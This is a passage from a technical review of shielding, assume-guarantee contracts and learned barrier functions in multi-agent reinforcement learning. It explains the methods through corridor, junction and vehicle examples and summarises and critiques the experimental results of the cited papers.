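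Shields that each guard part of a space are difficult to coordinate where their areas meet. Suppose that one shield guards cells 1–3 of the corridor and another guards cells 4–6. A robot can move from cell 4 to cell 3 only if the second shield lets it leave and the first lets it enter. If another robot is staying in cell 3, the first shield blocks the move and the robot in cell 4 stays where it is. To prevent a collision, the second shield must therefore keep other robots out of cell 4 until that robot has left.

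ElSayed-Aly and colleagues prove that factored shields are as safe as a central one. Factored shields are more restrictive, though, because each has to allow for refusals by the others. The engineer also has to divide the state space by hand.

### Tests on grid maps and in open space

In the first experiments, two robots had to cross each of four grid maps to reach their targets. A robot lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting the other robot, and gained 100 for reaching its target. The robots learned by CQ-learning, in which each robot acts independently except where it has detected conflicts with others. The table shows averages over ten training runs of 1,000 episodes each. No collisions occurred when either type of shield was used.

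| Map | Fewest possible steps | Collisions without a shield | Steps: none / central / factored | Reward: none / central / factored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 0.4 | 8.7 / 7.0 / 7.3 | 89.5 / 93.9 / 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 0.2 | 11.0 / 12.1 / 13.2 | 89.0 / 88.4 / 84.9 |
| MIT | 18 | 0.9 | 42.9 / 28.4 / 30.0 | 30.4 / 73.9 / 38.0 |
| SUNY | 10 | 0.3 | 14.0 / 12.0 / 14.0 | 84.8 / 88.4 / 83.8 |

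The collision counts appear to be totals over ten test episodes. Independent Q-learning, in which each robot ignores the other, had a count of 72.6 on the SUNY map and an average reward of −160. If that were the count per episode, collisions alone would have taken more than 2,000 points off the reward.

With the central shield, the robots earned more reward and needed fewer steps on three of the four maps. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that removing unsafe actions can make learning more stable. The robots performed somewhat worse with the factored shields, and the drop was largest on the MIT map. There they needed only 1.6 more steps than with the central shield but earned 36 fewer points, presumably because they hit walls or received penalties from the shields.

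On the same map, independent Q-learning did better than any of these combinations, with 20.8 steps and no collisions in the tests. It had many collisions on the other three maps. With a higher collision penalty, the robots still collided, and on two maps they learned to stop pursuing their targets.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed every shield in under two minutes on a computer with an Intel i5 processor and 16 GB of memory. They do not give separate times for central and factored shields. On the grid maps, they could not compute a central shield for more than two robots.

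In one test of factored shields, four agents moved through an open space, with each shield covering a 5 × 5 block. The agents learned with MADDPG, which trains neural-network policies centrally and then runs them separately. During 20,000 training episodes, agents without shields had about 207 collisions in one task and 14,419 in the other, while agents with shields had none. The shields made little difference to reward in the first task, but in the second, the agents earned more without them.

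The zero counts confirm that the shields work as the proof predicts when the simulator matches the model.

Both types of shield also need the positions of all the agents they guard and a way to coordinate the replies. Later methods give each agent its own mask of allowed actions. For example, *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports zero collisions and high task completion for agents that see only part of their surroundings.

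### Shields that split and merge

Factored shields can delay robots even when there is no danger. Suppose two robots are moving to the right along the corridor, one in cell 3 and the other just behind it in cell 2. The front robot requests entry to cell 4. Because this request could be refused, the shield for cells 1–3 keeps the second robot out of cell 3 for now, even though both could have moved together.

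Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) remove the fixed borders in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent begins with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When agents come close together, their shields merge so that one shield can check their joint movement. When the agents separate, the shields split again to save computation. The program computes these shields during operation and never has to enumerate the whole state space.

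On grid maps with four robots, dynamic shields prevented all collisions, and the robots needed fewer steps than with factored shields. Xiao and colleagues also tested dynamic shields in an unbounded space where robots have momentum and need room to brake. Factored shields can't be used there because they would have to be computed in advance for the entire space. The table compares using dynamic shields to penalizing collisions in a task where robots must spread out to their targets. All the robots used MADDPG.

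| Robots | Collisions with penalty only | Collisions with dynamic shields | Reward with penalty only | Reward with dynamic shields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0 | −84 | −77 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 0 | −119 | −112 |
| 12 | 38.2 | 0 | −141 | −129 |

The guarantee is weaker than for a shield computed over the full game. Xiao and colleagues claim to prove safety at every step, but their argument covers only the k steps for which each shield is valid. It does not show that the next shield will start from a state where safety is still possible. In the heavy robot example, a shield with a two-step look-ahead would let A speed up while B advances, because the crash happens at the third step. By the time the shield detects the danger, every action leads to a crash. A three-step look-ahead would be enough here if the program computed a new shield at every step, but heavier robots would need a longer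 one.

Merging also saves nothing when all the robots gather in one place, because they then share one central shield. Xiao and colleagues did not analyse how the computing time grows.

In a further test, Xiao and colleagues replaced the known equations of motion with a neural network trained on 300,000 samples. The safety rate, apparently the share of time steps without a collision, stayed above 90% with four and eight robots. At 90%, one step in ten would still contain a collision. The robots in this test had no brakes, which may explain part of the decline. They acknowledge that errors in the learned model can accumulate and undermine the guarantee.

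### Shields based on probabilistic logic

A shield can also make unsafe actions less likely without ruling them out. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a small program with rules about which actions are safe and how certain each fact is. From these rules the shield calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s, and adjusts the agent's policy π:

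π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s).

The denominator is the average safety of the original policy, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a driver at the junction advances with probability 1/2 and, under the rules, advancing is 20% safe and waiting is 100% safe. The average is 60%, so the new probability of advancing is 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, or 1/6. If both drivers have this shield, the chance they enter together falls from 25% to about 3%.

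This method does not require a full model of how states change, and the work it requires grows linearly with the number of agents. But Chatterji and Acar guarantee only that the shielded policies are at least as safe on average as the original ones, not that any particular step is safe.

Like Marzari and Marchesini, they judge a team's safety agent by agent, here by each agent's own rules, so the team as a whole can still become less safe. For example, two robots might meet in a two-lane aisle and each pick a lane at random. If both shields rate the north lane as 90% safe and the south lane as 50% safe, each robot will choose north 64% of the time. Each is now safer by its own rules, but the chance that they pick the same lane has risen from 50% to 54%.

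Most of the experiments are about cooperation rather than accidents. In the stag hunt, two players each choose between hunting a stag, which succeeds only if both do it, and catching a hare alone. Without shields, the agents settled on hares and earned about 2 points each. With a shield that rated hares as completely unsafe, they earned 5. The shield guaranteed this result because it left them only one action, hunting the stag.

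A version on a grid was harder, because the agents also had to find the stag and arrive together. A strong shield raised stags caught per episode from 0.09 to 77 and total reward during training from 14 to 387. Penalties for hunting a stag alone also doubled, from 5.5 to 11.1. "Safe" here means that agents follow the designer's rule, even if this exposes them to more failed hunts.

Chatterji and Acar also gave shields to only some members of a group of five. When all five used the same neural networks, the agents without shields became more cooperative too. This could reduce the number of shields a team needs, but the guarantee does not cover the unshielded agents.

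### When a safe team never finishes

A shield that prevents every violation may also keep a team from finishing its task. If the robot in cell 3 of the corridor has to reach cell 6 and the robot in cell 4 has to reach cell 1, the shield prevents a collision, but neither robot can arrive because they cannot pass each other. Even with a passing bay beside the corridor, a robot may keep proposing to drive forward while the shield keeps replacing this with "stay". If the policy always makes the same choice in the same state, the robots will remain stuck. Robots that move through continuous space rather than between cells can also get stuck. *The Before, During, and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (2022) proves that three robots with collision-avoidance constraints can come to rest at the minimum permitted distance, short of their goals.

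The shields of Georgescu and colleagues solve part of this problem by also blocking actions that might make the goal unreachable. For example, they stop two robots that cannot reverse from entering a corridor from opposite ends. The robots can therefore still reach the goal, as long as the model's assumptions hold, but the shield doesn't force them to, and both may wait outside the corridor for ever.

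*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) presents shields that enforce progress towards a goal. Before the agents start operating, a program analyses the graph of possible transitions and identifies actions they must never take, actions they must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions that lead towards the goal. If the agents keep returning to states where such a group is available, they must keep taking actions from it.

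To enforce this, the shield counts how often the agents have passed up a group of useful actions. It multiplies this count by a strength γ, adds the result to the probability of those actions, and rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, a robot beside the passing bay might wait with probability 0.9 and pull in with probability 0.1. With γ = 0.5, the probability of pulling in rises to 0.6/1.5 = 40% after one missed opportunity and to 1.1/2 = 55% after two. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the shield removes waiting after 34 missed opportunities, and the robot has to pull in.

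Anand and colleagues prove that the resulting policy meets both the safety and the progress requirements from every state where this is possible. They need to know the transition graph but not the transition probabilities or the rewards. The guarantee sets no deadline for progress. A larger γ brings the agents to the goal more often but lowers the reward they earn from their original task. An operator can adjust γ at any time.

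The test most relevant to teams simulates two cooks who share a kitchen and must keep producing soups that meet extra requirements. The graphs had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states, and computing a shield took up to about an hour on a 32-core machine with up to 256 GB of memory. The test did not measure how well the cooks worked.

A test with a single spacecraft shows how much enforcing progress can help. The spacecraft had learned to land safely but not to aim for a landing pad.

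| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| Safety and progress | 87% | 4,650 |

The shield for this test used a simple 60 × 60 grid that left out the craft's speed and angle, so the proof did not apply. The shield still guided the craft to the pad in most of the 200 simulations.

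## Promises between agents that recover lost cooperation

Separate shields for each agent can block actions that are safe as long as the other agents cooperate. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a small example. Two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team is unsafe only if both choose 1, and it gets the highest reward if agent 1 chooses 1 and agent 2 chooses 0. The junction works the same way if 0 means waiting, 1 means advancing and vehicle A has the more urgent trip.

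| | B waits (0) | B advances (1) |
|---|---|---|
| A waits (0) | Safe | Safe |
| A advances (1) | Safe, highest reward | Crash |

A central shield can allow all three safe combinations because it receives both choices before the vehicles move. A shield that controls only A does not receive B's choice. If it has to keep A safe whatever B does, it must forbid A from advancing. B's shield must likewise stop B, so both vehicles wait forever.

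Now suppose B promises always to wait. A's shield can then let A advance, and the team can earn the highest reward again. A contract is a set of such promises, one per agent, that together imply the team's safety property.

The promise stops B from going first, even though that was also safe. Some loss of safe combinations is unavoidable when agents choose independently. If each vehicle had both actions available, all four combinations could occur, including the crash. The combinations that independent choices allow always form a complete rectangle in the table. The largest safe rectangles here are the top row and the left column, and only the left column contains the best combination.

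### Splitting a central shield

In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Melcer, Amato and Tripakis split a central shield into one shield per agent. For each state, their program picks one safe joint action and then tries to add actions for one agent at a time. It accepts an addition only if every new combination of actions is safe.

At the junction, the program might start with both vehicles waiting. It can let A advance, since B is waiting. It then cannot let B advance too, because that would allow the crash, so A has right of way. The order in which the program checks the vehicles is arbitrary and does not depend on reward. If it had checked B first, B would have right of way, and the team would have lost its best outcome.

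A shield's rules may depend on past events, such as whether a teammate has picked up a load. An agent that cannot see the pick-up cannot tell which rules now apply. The program therefore also rejects any addition that would leave an agent unable to work out the shield's next state from what it observes.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two robots on the four grid maps that ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had used. Computing the central shield took about five minutes on a laptop, and splitting it took less than 30 seconds. On average, the central shield allowed 23.30 joint actions per state and the split shields allowed 22.07. Splitting removed only about 5% of the options because right of way matters only when robots get in each other's way, which is rare.

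In another task, two particles with momentum had to swap places without colliding or drifting too far apart. The table shows average rewards for some of the tests, and its last column gives the number of violations in 100 test episodes without a shield. No violations occurred with either type of shield.

| Task | Central shield | Split shields | No shield | Violations without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
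| ISR map, fixed start | 90.4 | 89.9 | 90.0 | 12.3 |
| Pentagon map, fixed start | 89.0 | 82.0 | 89.7 | 4.8 |
| SUNY map, fixed start | 83.3 | 86.6 | 86.2 | 0 |
| Particles, speed visible, random start | 94.6 | 94.6 | 93.7 | 2.8 |
| Particles, speed hidden, random start | 70.8 | 80.5 | 33.2 | 115.7 |

Shields helped most when the agents could not observe their relative speed. The learned policies had no memory, so they could not work it out. The shields inferred it by tracking changes in relative position.

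Splitting the central shield does not avoid state explosion, because the program needs the whole shield before it can split it. The central shield for the grid maps covered only two robots and recorded only their relative position, yet it had 71,130 states before Melcer and colleagues removed duplicates and unreachable states.

### Promises made in a fixed order

In *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) replace the central shield with a separate shield for each agent, computed from the few variables that the agent observes. Such a shield often does not exist unless the agent can assume something about the others, so the method uses assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from software verification. Each component is proved to satisfy a statement of the form "if assumption A holds, this component guarantees G", and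 these statements are combined into a proof about the whole system.

The main example is a line of cars in which each controlled car follows the one in front. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres. A car's shield can control the gap ahead, but cannot stop the car behind from hitting it. After a crash, both cars stop and can no longer control their gaps. So no shield can guarantee a safe gap ahead of a car in the middle of the line.

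The rearmost car has nobody behind it, so it can promise to keep its gap safe without assuming anything. The next car can rely on that promise when it makes its own, and so on towards the front. Each agent may use only promises that come earlier in the order, so two agents can't each use the other's promise to justify their own.

Computing separate shields took far less time than computing a central one. For two controlled cars behind a lead car, with a maximum gap of 200 metres, Brorholt and colleagues stopped computing the central shield after 12 hours, when it was less than 3% complete. At that rate, it would have taken more than 16 days. A shield for one car with the same maximum gap took 6.5 seconds. When they reduced the gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds. Because all the cars follow the same rules, the same shield works for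 every car in a line of ten.

The agents can also learn one after another, which Brorholt and colleagues call cascading learning. Training runs in the opposite direction to the promises. The car directly behind the lead car learns first, because the promises protect it from the cars behind and it only has to react to the lead car. The next car then learns to follow a car whose policy is already fixed. Each car minimises only its own cost, so the result may not be the best for the whole line.

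The cost is the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, so shorter gaps are better. Cascading learning reduced it to 26,435, an average gap of about 29 metres. A single shielded policy for all nine controlled cars hardly improved on random driving, which had a cost of 71,871, or about 80 metres per gap. The best policy that MAPPO learned without a shield had a cost of 16,854, but Brorholt and colleagues examined its driving and found that the cars followed each other very closely, at the risk of a crash. Other MAPPO policies often had costs above 100,000 because of penalties for unsafe gaps.

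Enforcing safety reduced performance less in a second test, with ten chemical production units that supply each other. No tank may exceed 50 litres, and the two units that supply customers must not run dry. One of these two cannot meet peak demand from its outside supplier alone, so its shield depends on the units upstream. If every unit promises to keep its tank neither empty nor overfull, all ten can have shields, and computing the shields took less than a second. Cascading learning reached a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a central shielded policy and 291 for MAPPO without a shield.

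An engineer has to write the promises and find an order in which they work. Brorholt and colleagues call finding them "an art".

### Certifying all promises together

Sometimes no order of promises works. Suppose two robots stand on opposite ends of a balanced plank, and if either steps off, the plank tips and the other falls. Each robot promises to stay on. Whichever promise comes first cannot be guaranteed, because the other robot might still step off. Yet both robots are safe as long as they both stay on.

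Circular reasoning can go wrong, though, because "A stays on if B does, and B stays on if A does" is also true of two robots that step off together. Adalat and colleagues avoid this by checking all the promises at once against a model of what the agents' actions do.

The promises are formulas in a part of linear temporal logic that can express only safety properties. This part includes "always", "next" and a weaker form of "until", written W. For example, (¬in_B) W clear_A means that B stays out of the junction until A is clear, or for ever if A never clears it.

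A program first checks that the promises together imply the team's safety property. It then translates each promise into an automaton that enters a bad state as soon as an agent breaks the promise. Next, it combines these automata with the model of the environment. A state of this combined model, called the contract product, has the form

x = (s, q_1, …, q_n),

where s is the state of the environment and q_i is the current state of the automaton for agent i's promise. With 16 environment states and two automata of two states each, the junction has at most 16 × 2 × 2 = 64 combined states.

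The program then looks for the largest set of states in which the team can keep every promise for ever. It starts with W_0, the set of all combined states, and repeatedly removes some of them, much as for an ordinary shield:

A state x is in W_(k+1) exactly when no promise is broken in x and there are non-empty action sets R_1, …, R_n such that every joint action in R_1 × … × R_n leads only to states in W_k.

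When no more states can be removed, the remaining states form the winning region. The contract is certified if the promises imply the safety property and the initial state lies in this region.

Each state in the region has at least one suitable group of action sets, and R_i becomes agent i's mask, the list of actions it may choose from. If there are several groups, the program picks the one with the most actions in total. On the plank, the only suitable sets are "stay" for both robots. At the junction, with the promise that B always waits, A's mask contains both actions and B's contains only waiting.

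A single joint action, with one action per agent, also counts as a rectangle. The winning region is therefore as large as it would be under a central shield that enforces the same promises. Independent masks reduce only the choice of actions within that region.

### Why the masks keep the team safe

Adalat and colleagues prove that every promise and the team's safety property hold on every run if the contract is certified, the team starts in the initial state, and every agent always chooses from its mask.

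The proof is by induction on time. Certification ensures that the team starts inside the winning region. If the team is inside at step t, every possible next state is also inside, whatever combination of actions the agents choose from their masks, because the program only accepted action sets with this property. So the team never leaves the region.

No state in the region contains a broken promise, and the automata would have detected any violation when it happened, so all the promises hold throughout the run. Together they imply the safety property. This resolves the circularity, because at each step every agent relies only on promises that have held so far and on masks that prevent them from being broken for one more step.

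As with an ordinary shield, the guarantee also covers training. The team may switch to another certified contract only between episodes. If A were already in the junction when a new contract gave B right of way, the team might be in a state that the new certificate does not cover.

### Choosing a contract by its reward

Some safe contracts allow better outcomes than others. "B always waits" and "A always waits" both prevent a crash, but only the first allows the best outcome. Adalat and colleagues therefore generate many candidate contracts before training and keep the certified ones in a library.

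They prove that if the library contains a contract whose masks allow the best safe policy's action in every state that policy reaches, the best policy under that contract earns as much as the best safe policy overall. The theorem covers policies that always choose the same action in the same state, which are sufficient in their setting when the full state is visible.

Promises detailed enough to leave each agent only its best action would meet this condition, but an engineer who could write them would already know the best policy. The theorem is more useful when a simple promise is enough, as at the junction.

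During training, a selector tries out the contracts in blocks of five or ten episodes. It gives each contract C a score,

μ_C + β × √(ln(1 + N) / N_C),

and picks the highest. Here μ_C is the average team reward under the contract, N_C is the number of blocks that used it and N is the total number of blocks. Older blocks count for less, because the agents' policies keep changing. The second term favours contracts with little recent data, and β controls how strongly.

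Suppose one contract has an average reward of 5.0 over four blocks and another has 4.5 over one block. With β = 1, their scores are about 5.67 and 5.84, so the selector tries the second contract again.

Adalat and colleagues state that they have no guarantee that the selector settles on the best contract. A contract may do badly at first only because the agents have not yet learned to use it. In one task, the researchers set β to zero so that the selector would not keep returning to contracts with low rewards, but a contract with a poor first result may then never be tried again.

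### Six tasks for two or three agents

Adalat and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks.

| Task | Learning agents | What must always hold | Contracts considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatland | 2 trains on a single track | No train is deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 |
| Connector | 2 agents that lay routes across a grid | Nobody blocks a route reserved for another agent | 4,097 | 81 |
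| Level-Based Foraging | 2 agents that collect food | No attempt to lift food fails for lack of help | 4,097 | 390 |
| RWARE | 2 warehouse robots | An empty robot makes way for one that carries a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | 2 door holders and a runner | The runner has a way back until it reaches the goal | 2 | 1 |
| Car Platoon | 2 cars behind a lead car | Every gap stays within its limits | 12,001 | 22 |

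Only the car platoon involves crashes. The other properties are mostly rules of cooperation, such as giving way or not lifting food alone, so the tests show whether promises can coordinate a team more than whether they prevent physical harm.

Pressure Plate shows most clearly what promises can add. Two doors stand between the runner and the goal, and each is open only while a teammate stands on its plate. Without promises, either teammate might walk away and trap the runner, so the runner's shield keeps it out of both doorways and it can never reach the goal. In the certified contract, each teammate promises to stay on its plate, once there, until someone reaches the goal. The runner promises never to go where it has no way back. Under this contract, the runner can pass through the doors.

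Ordinary separate shields do not exist for the full safety property in this task, in Connector or in RWARE. In Connector, an agent cannot stop another from entering its reserved cell. In the RWARE queue, an empty robot can only get out of the way if the robots around it make compatible moves at the same step, so none of its actions is safe against everything they might do.

These "ordinary" shields allow an action only if it is safe whatever the teammates do. Melcer and colleagues' method allows at least one joint action whenever a central shield exists, provided the agents share the necessary information. It might also have worked in these tasks, but it does not appear among the methods tested.

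The search mostly found different ways to divide the same requirement. In each task, at most two of the certified contracts required anything beyond the safety property, and in RWARE none did. In the foraging task, 390 contracts passed certification, but Adalat and colleagues describe the library as small, so the selector probably chose among far fewer. In Pressure Plate it had only one contract. The experiments are therefore a weak test of how well the selector would choose among many contracts.

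### Contracts compared with cost limits

Adalat and colleagues compared 15 learning methods. Five have no safety mechanism: IPPO and IQL, which train agents independently; MAPPO; Joint-PPO, which trains one policy for the whole team; and PQN-VDN, which adds up the agents' value estimates. They also ran these five with ordinary shields where possible, and ran IPPO and IQL with contracts. The remaining three are constrained learners with a cost limit of zero.

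Two of the constrained learners, IPPO-Lagrangian and IQL-Lagrangian, use Lagrange multipliers that start at zero, so at first only the ordinary reward can discourage violations. If the average cost is 1 at every update, the multiplier takes 20 updates to reach 1.

The third, ICPO, is a form of constrained policy optimisation in which each agent learns separately. A small network estimates the chance of a violation within the next 20 steps, and the algorithm adds this estimate to the cost, so an agent can learn to avoid a dangerous approach as well as the violation itself. But the network learns from recorded violations, so some must happen first.

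If the model is correct, agents with certified contracts avoid violations from the first training step. In the three tasks where ordinary shields could enforce the full property, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields. Their reward approached that of Joint-PPO with a central shield, which has the advantage of choosing all actions together.

Adalat and colleagues published rewards and violations as learning curves, without final numbers, so it is hard to tell how much the contracts increased reward or how often the constrained learners broke the rules. They ran each method three times, for a million steps per run.

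Average training times were nearly identical. IPPO with contracts and IPPO-Lagrangian both took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours, depending on the task, and ICPO took between 0.78 and 1.09 hours. These times exclude building the contract library, which constrained learners do not need.

The two approaches also start with different information, because only the contracts rely on a model. The comparison leaves out MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which train the agents together and might have coordinated better than the three independent constrained learners. The results therefore support using contracts when a good model is available, but do not show how contracts compare with the best constrained team methods.

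### What certification requires

Like any shield, a certified contract depends on an accurate model. Here the model must also be finite and label every state correctly. Building such a model is difficult even for simple simulations. Melcer and colleagues report writing several versions of their models, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate ones.

Certification also has to check the joint states of all agents together with the automata, so it leads to the same state explosion as a central shield, even though each agent ends up with its own mask. Brorholt and colleagues' method scales better because each shield covers only a few variables, but it needs promises that work in a fixed order. Adalat and colleagues' tasks had at most three learning agents, while Brorholt and colleagues controlled nine cars.

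The search for contracts covers only formulas up to depth 2, such as "always p" and "next p", and it leaves out W, the weak form of "until". It therefore could not have produced a promise that B waits only until A is clear, which is much more practical at a junction than a promise to wait for ever.

The designer can make up for this with suitable labels. In Flatland, the model already contains a label for whether one train gives way to another, so the short formula "always p" can express a complicated rule. Much of the knowledge about how to cooperate may therefore come from the designer.

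### When agents cannot tell which actions are safe

Certification does not ensure that each agent can work out its own mask from what it observes. Adalat and colleagues treat that ability as a separate condition and give each agent enough extra information to meet it. On a real robot, that information would have to come from sensors, memory or messages.

In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Yang and Yoshida measured what happens when agents see too little. Each agent's shield lists all the states that fit the agent's observations so far and allows only actions that are safe in all of them. The shield fails if no action is safe in every listed state. The table shows results on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, where the agents chose at random among the permitted actions.

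| Agents | Distance they can see | Shield failed | All agents reached their targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 cells | 32.5% | 29.5% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 0% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 2.2% | 53.3% |

No collisions occurred in any of these tests, but a shield that fails leaves an agent without an action known to be safe. A stricter shield never failed, because it mostly kept the agents where they were. Fewer than 1% of the three-agent teams on this grid reached their targets with the stricter shield.

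*Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops the requirement that all agents observe the same information. A related poster, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding* (Tripakis and Amato, 2024), explains that agents with little visibility have to agree on a protocol in advance. A program finds this protocol by turning the safety requirements into a large set of true-or-false constraints. Letting agents remember a limited number of past observations helps, but makes the computation take longer.

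### Promises that may sometimes fail

A promise that must hold on every run can be too strict for a robot with unreliable motors. Adalat and colleagues name promises with probabilities or numerical targets as future work. In *Contract-Based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements*, Dewes and Dimitrova (2025) develop contracts that measure how well a team meets a requirement instead of only whether it does. They use these contracts to design and verify systems, not to train agents.

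In *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams*, Klukas and Neary (2026) use contracts that each cover one subtask and set a time limit and a required probability of success. If a task has three subtasks and each fails in at most 3% of runs, the union bound guarantees that the whole task succeeds in at least 91% of runs.

In their example, a chess king has to reach a throne behind several gates, while a knight and a rook stand on pressure plates to open them. The program assigns the subtasks, trains each piece on its own part and measures how often that piece succeeds. It then reassigns subtasks or changes the required success probabilities until the team meets its target or the training budget runs out. For example, a piece that can jump over walls may take over a plate that another piece cannot reach.

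Across three tasks with five training runs each, the finished teams succeeded in every test, and comparable methods needed about 7 to 11 times as much training time. These contracts concern task completion, and nothing blocks unsafe actions during training. They also assume that agents not involved in a subtask can stay idle without getting in the way. This holds for the chess pieces because they can share a cell, but a warehouse robot that stops in an aisle blocks it.

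## Learned barrier functions for large robot teams

Shields and certified contracts need a finite model of the whole team, which limits them to a few agents. For drones and cars, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h that turns the current state into a number. States with h of at least zero form the safe set, which must not contain any collisions. The function is valid if, everywhere in the safe set, the robots have some possible command that satisfies

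dh/dt ≥ −α × h,

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At h = 0 it may not fall at all, so a team that starts in the safe set and always satisfies the condition never leaves it.

### Two vehicles closing on each other

Suppose two vehicles drive towards each other on a narrow road and must stay at least 2 metres apart. Let h be the distance between them minus 2. If their speeds are v_A and v_B, h falls at the rate v_A + v_B, so the condition becomes v_A + v_B ≤ α × h.

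A safety filter changes the commanded speeds as little as possible to meet this condition. If both drivers command 2 metres per second, the filter finds the speeds that

minimise (v_A − 2)² + (v_B − 2)², subject to v_A + v_B ≤ α × h.

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve quickly when it is small. With α = 1 per second, the results are:

| Distance | h | Highest total speed | Speed of each vehicle |
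|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 4 | 4 m/s | 2 m/s (unchanged) |
| 5 m | 3 | 3 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3 m | 1 | 1 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 0 | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The vehicles approach the limit more and more slowly. Three seconds after they are 5 metres apart, they are still 2.15 metres apart. With a smaller α, the filter starts to slow the vehicles when they are farther apart, at 10 metres for α = 0.5 compared with 4 metres for α = 2.

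The guarantee assumes that the condition holds at every instant. If α = 2 and the filter recalculates only once per second, it leaves the speeds unchanged when the vehicles are 5 metres apart, and a second later they are 1 metre apart.

It also assumes that the vehicles can change speed instantly. If each can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, two vehicles approaching each other at 2 metres per second each need a total of 4 metres to stop. When they are 5 metres apart, they have only 3 metres to stop in, so no command can keep them at least 2 metres apart. Distance minus 2 is therefore not a valid barrier function. Subtracting the braking distance as well gives h = 3 − 4 = −1, which places this state outside the safe set. For cars that steer or drones that tilt, engineers struggle to find such a formula by hand.

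### Computing h from nearby robots

A central filter needs one condition for every pair of robots, which means 496 conditions for 32 robots and 523,776 for 1,024. Robots can avoid the central calculation if each robot in a pair takes half the responsibility for meeting their condition. Two robots 5 metres apart would then each keep their own speed at or below 1.5 metres per second. This is safe but stricter than necessary, because a central filter would also accept one robot moving at 2.5 metres per second and the other at 0.5.

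In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to compute the barrier function h for each robot from its own state and the states of its neighbours. A second network, trained at the same time, chooses the robot's actions.

The number of neighbours changes as the robots move, but an ordinary network takes an input of fixed length. Qin and colleagues therefore compute a separate list of features for each neighbour and keep the largest value of each feature. If two neighbours produce (0.2, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.1), the result is (0.7, 0.9). The order of the neighbours makes no difference, and a third neighbour would not make the list longer, so the same networks can control a team of any size.

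Zhang, So and colleagues developed this idea further in *GCBF+* (2024), before some of them worked on Def-MARL. They represent the team as a graph, linking each robot to the robots and obstacle points within its sensing range. The network gives each neighbour a weight and adds up the weighted features. In tests, the weight fell to almost zero as a neighbour reached the edge of the sensing range, so the barrier function h did not jump when robots entered or left range.

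Zhang and colleagues prove that one valid barrier function of this kind can keep a team of any size safe, provided the team starts in the safe set and every robot's commands always satisfy the barrier condition. The result holds for any team size because each robot's condition involves only the robots within its range, and only a limited number can fit there without colliding.

However, a function is valid only if the condition can be met in every arrangement that may occur in a large team. Eight robots cannot produce all of these arrangements, so even with the theorem, a successful check on eight robots does not prove that the function is valid for 1,024.

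### The training loss

GCBF+ trains both networks by minimising a loss with four terms. It uses α = 1 and a small margin of 0.02.

| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Safe states | h below 0.02 in a state labelled safe |
| Unsafe states | h above −0.02 in a state labelled unsafe |
| Rate of change | dh/dt + h below 0.02 |
| Action | A difference between the network's action and the safety filter's |

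For example, if h falls from 0.50 to 0.48 in one time step of 0.03 seconds, its rate of change is about −0.67. Adding h = 0.50 gives −0.17, which misses the target by 0.19. Training can reduce the resulting penalty by changing h or the robots' actions. Since h also depends on the neighbours' positions, the correction affects the neighbours' actions too. The condition can therefore fail if a neighbour uses a different policy after training.

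A state is labelled unsafe if the robot is in a collision. It is labelled safe if the current policy keeps the robot out of collisions for a set number of steps afterwards, usually 32, or about one second. All other states stay unlabelled, because a robot that has not crashed yet may already be unable to stop. In a test with simple acceleration-controlled robots, a look-ahead of only four steps lowered the safety rate. With 64 steps, all the robots stayed safe and 98% reached their goals.

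The action term in GCBF+ solved a problem in an earlier version from 2023, which imitated a simple controller that steers towards the goal and ignores collisions. Near an obstacle, copying this controller conflicts with the safety terms, so training had to sacrifice some safety or some progress. GCBF+ instead imitates the output of a safety filter, which picks the command closest to the simple controller's that still satisfies the current barrier condition. In principle, all four terms can then reach zero together.

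The filter has to solve a single problem for the whole team, but GCBF+ uses it only during training. Training takes about three hours on a desktop computer with one graphics card. Each robot then runs a 1.5-megabyte network on local observations. Nothing checks the network's actions during operation, as a shield would.

### Tests with up to 1,024 robots

Zhang and colleagues trained GCBF+ with eight robots and eight obstacles, then tested it on much larger teams of widely varying density. Each robot had a radius of 0.05 and a sensing range of 0.5, in the same units as the areas below.

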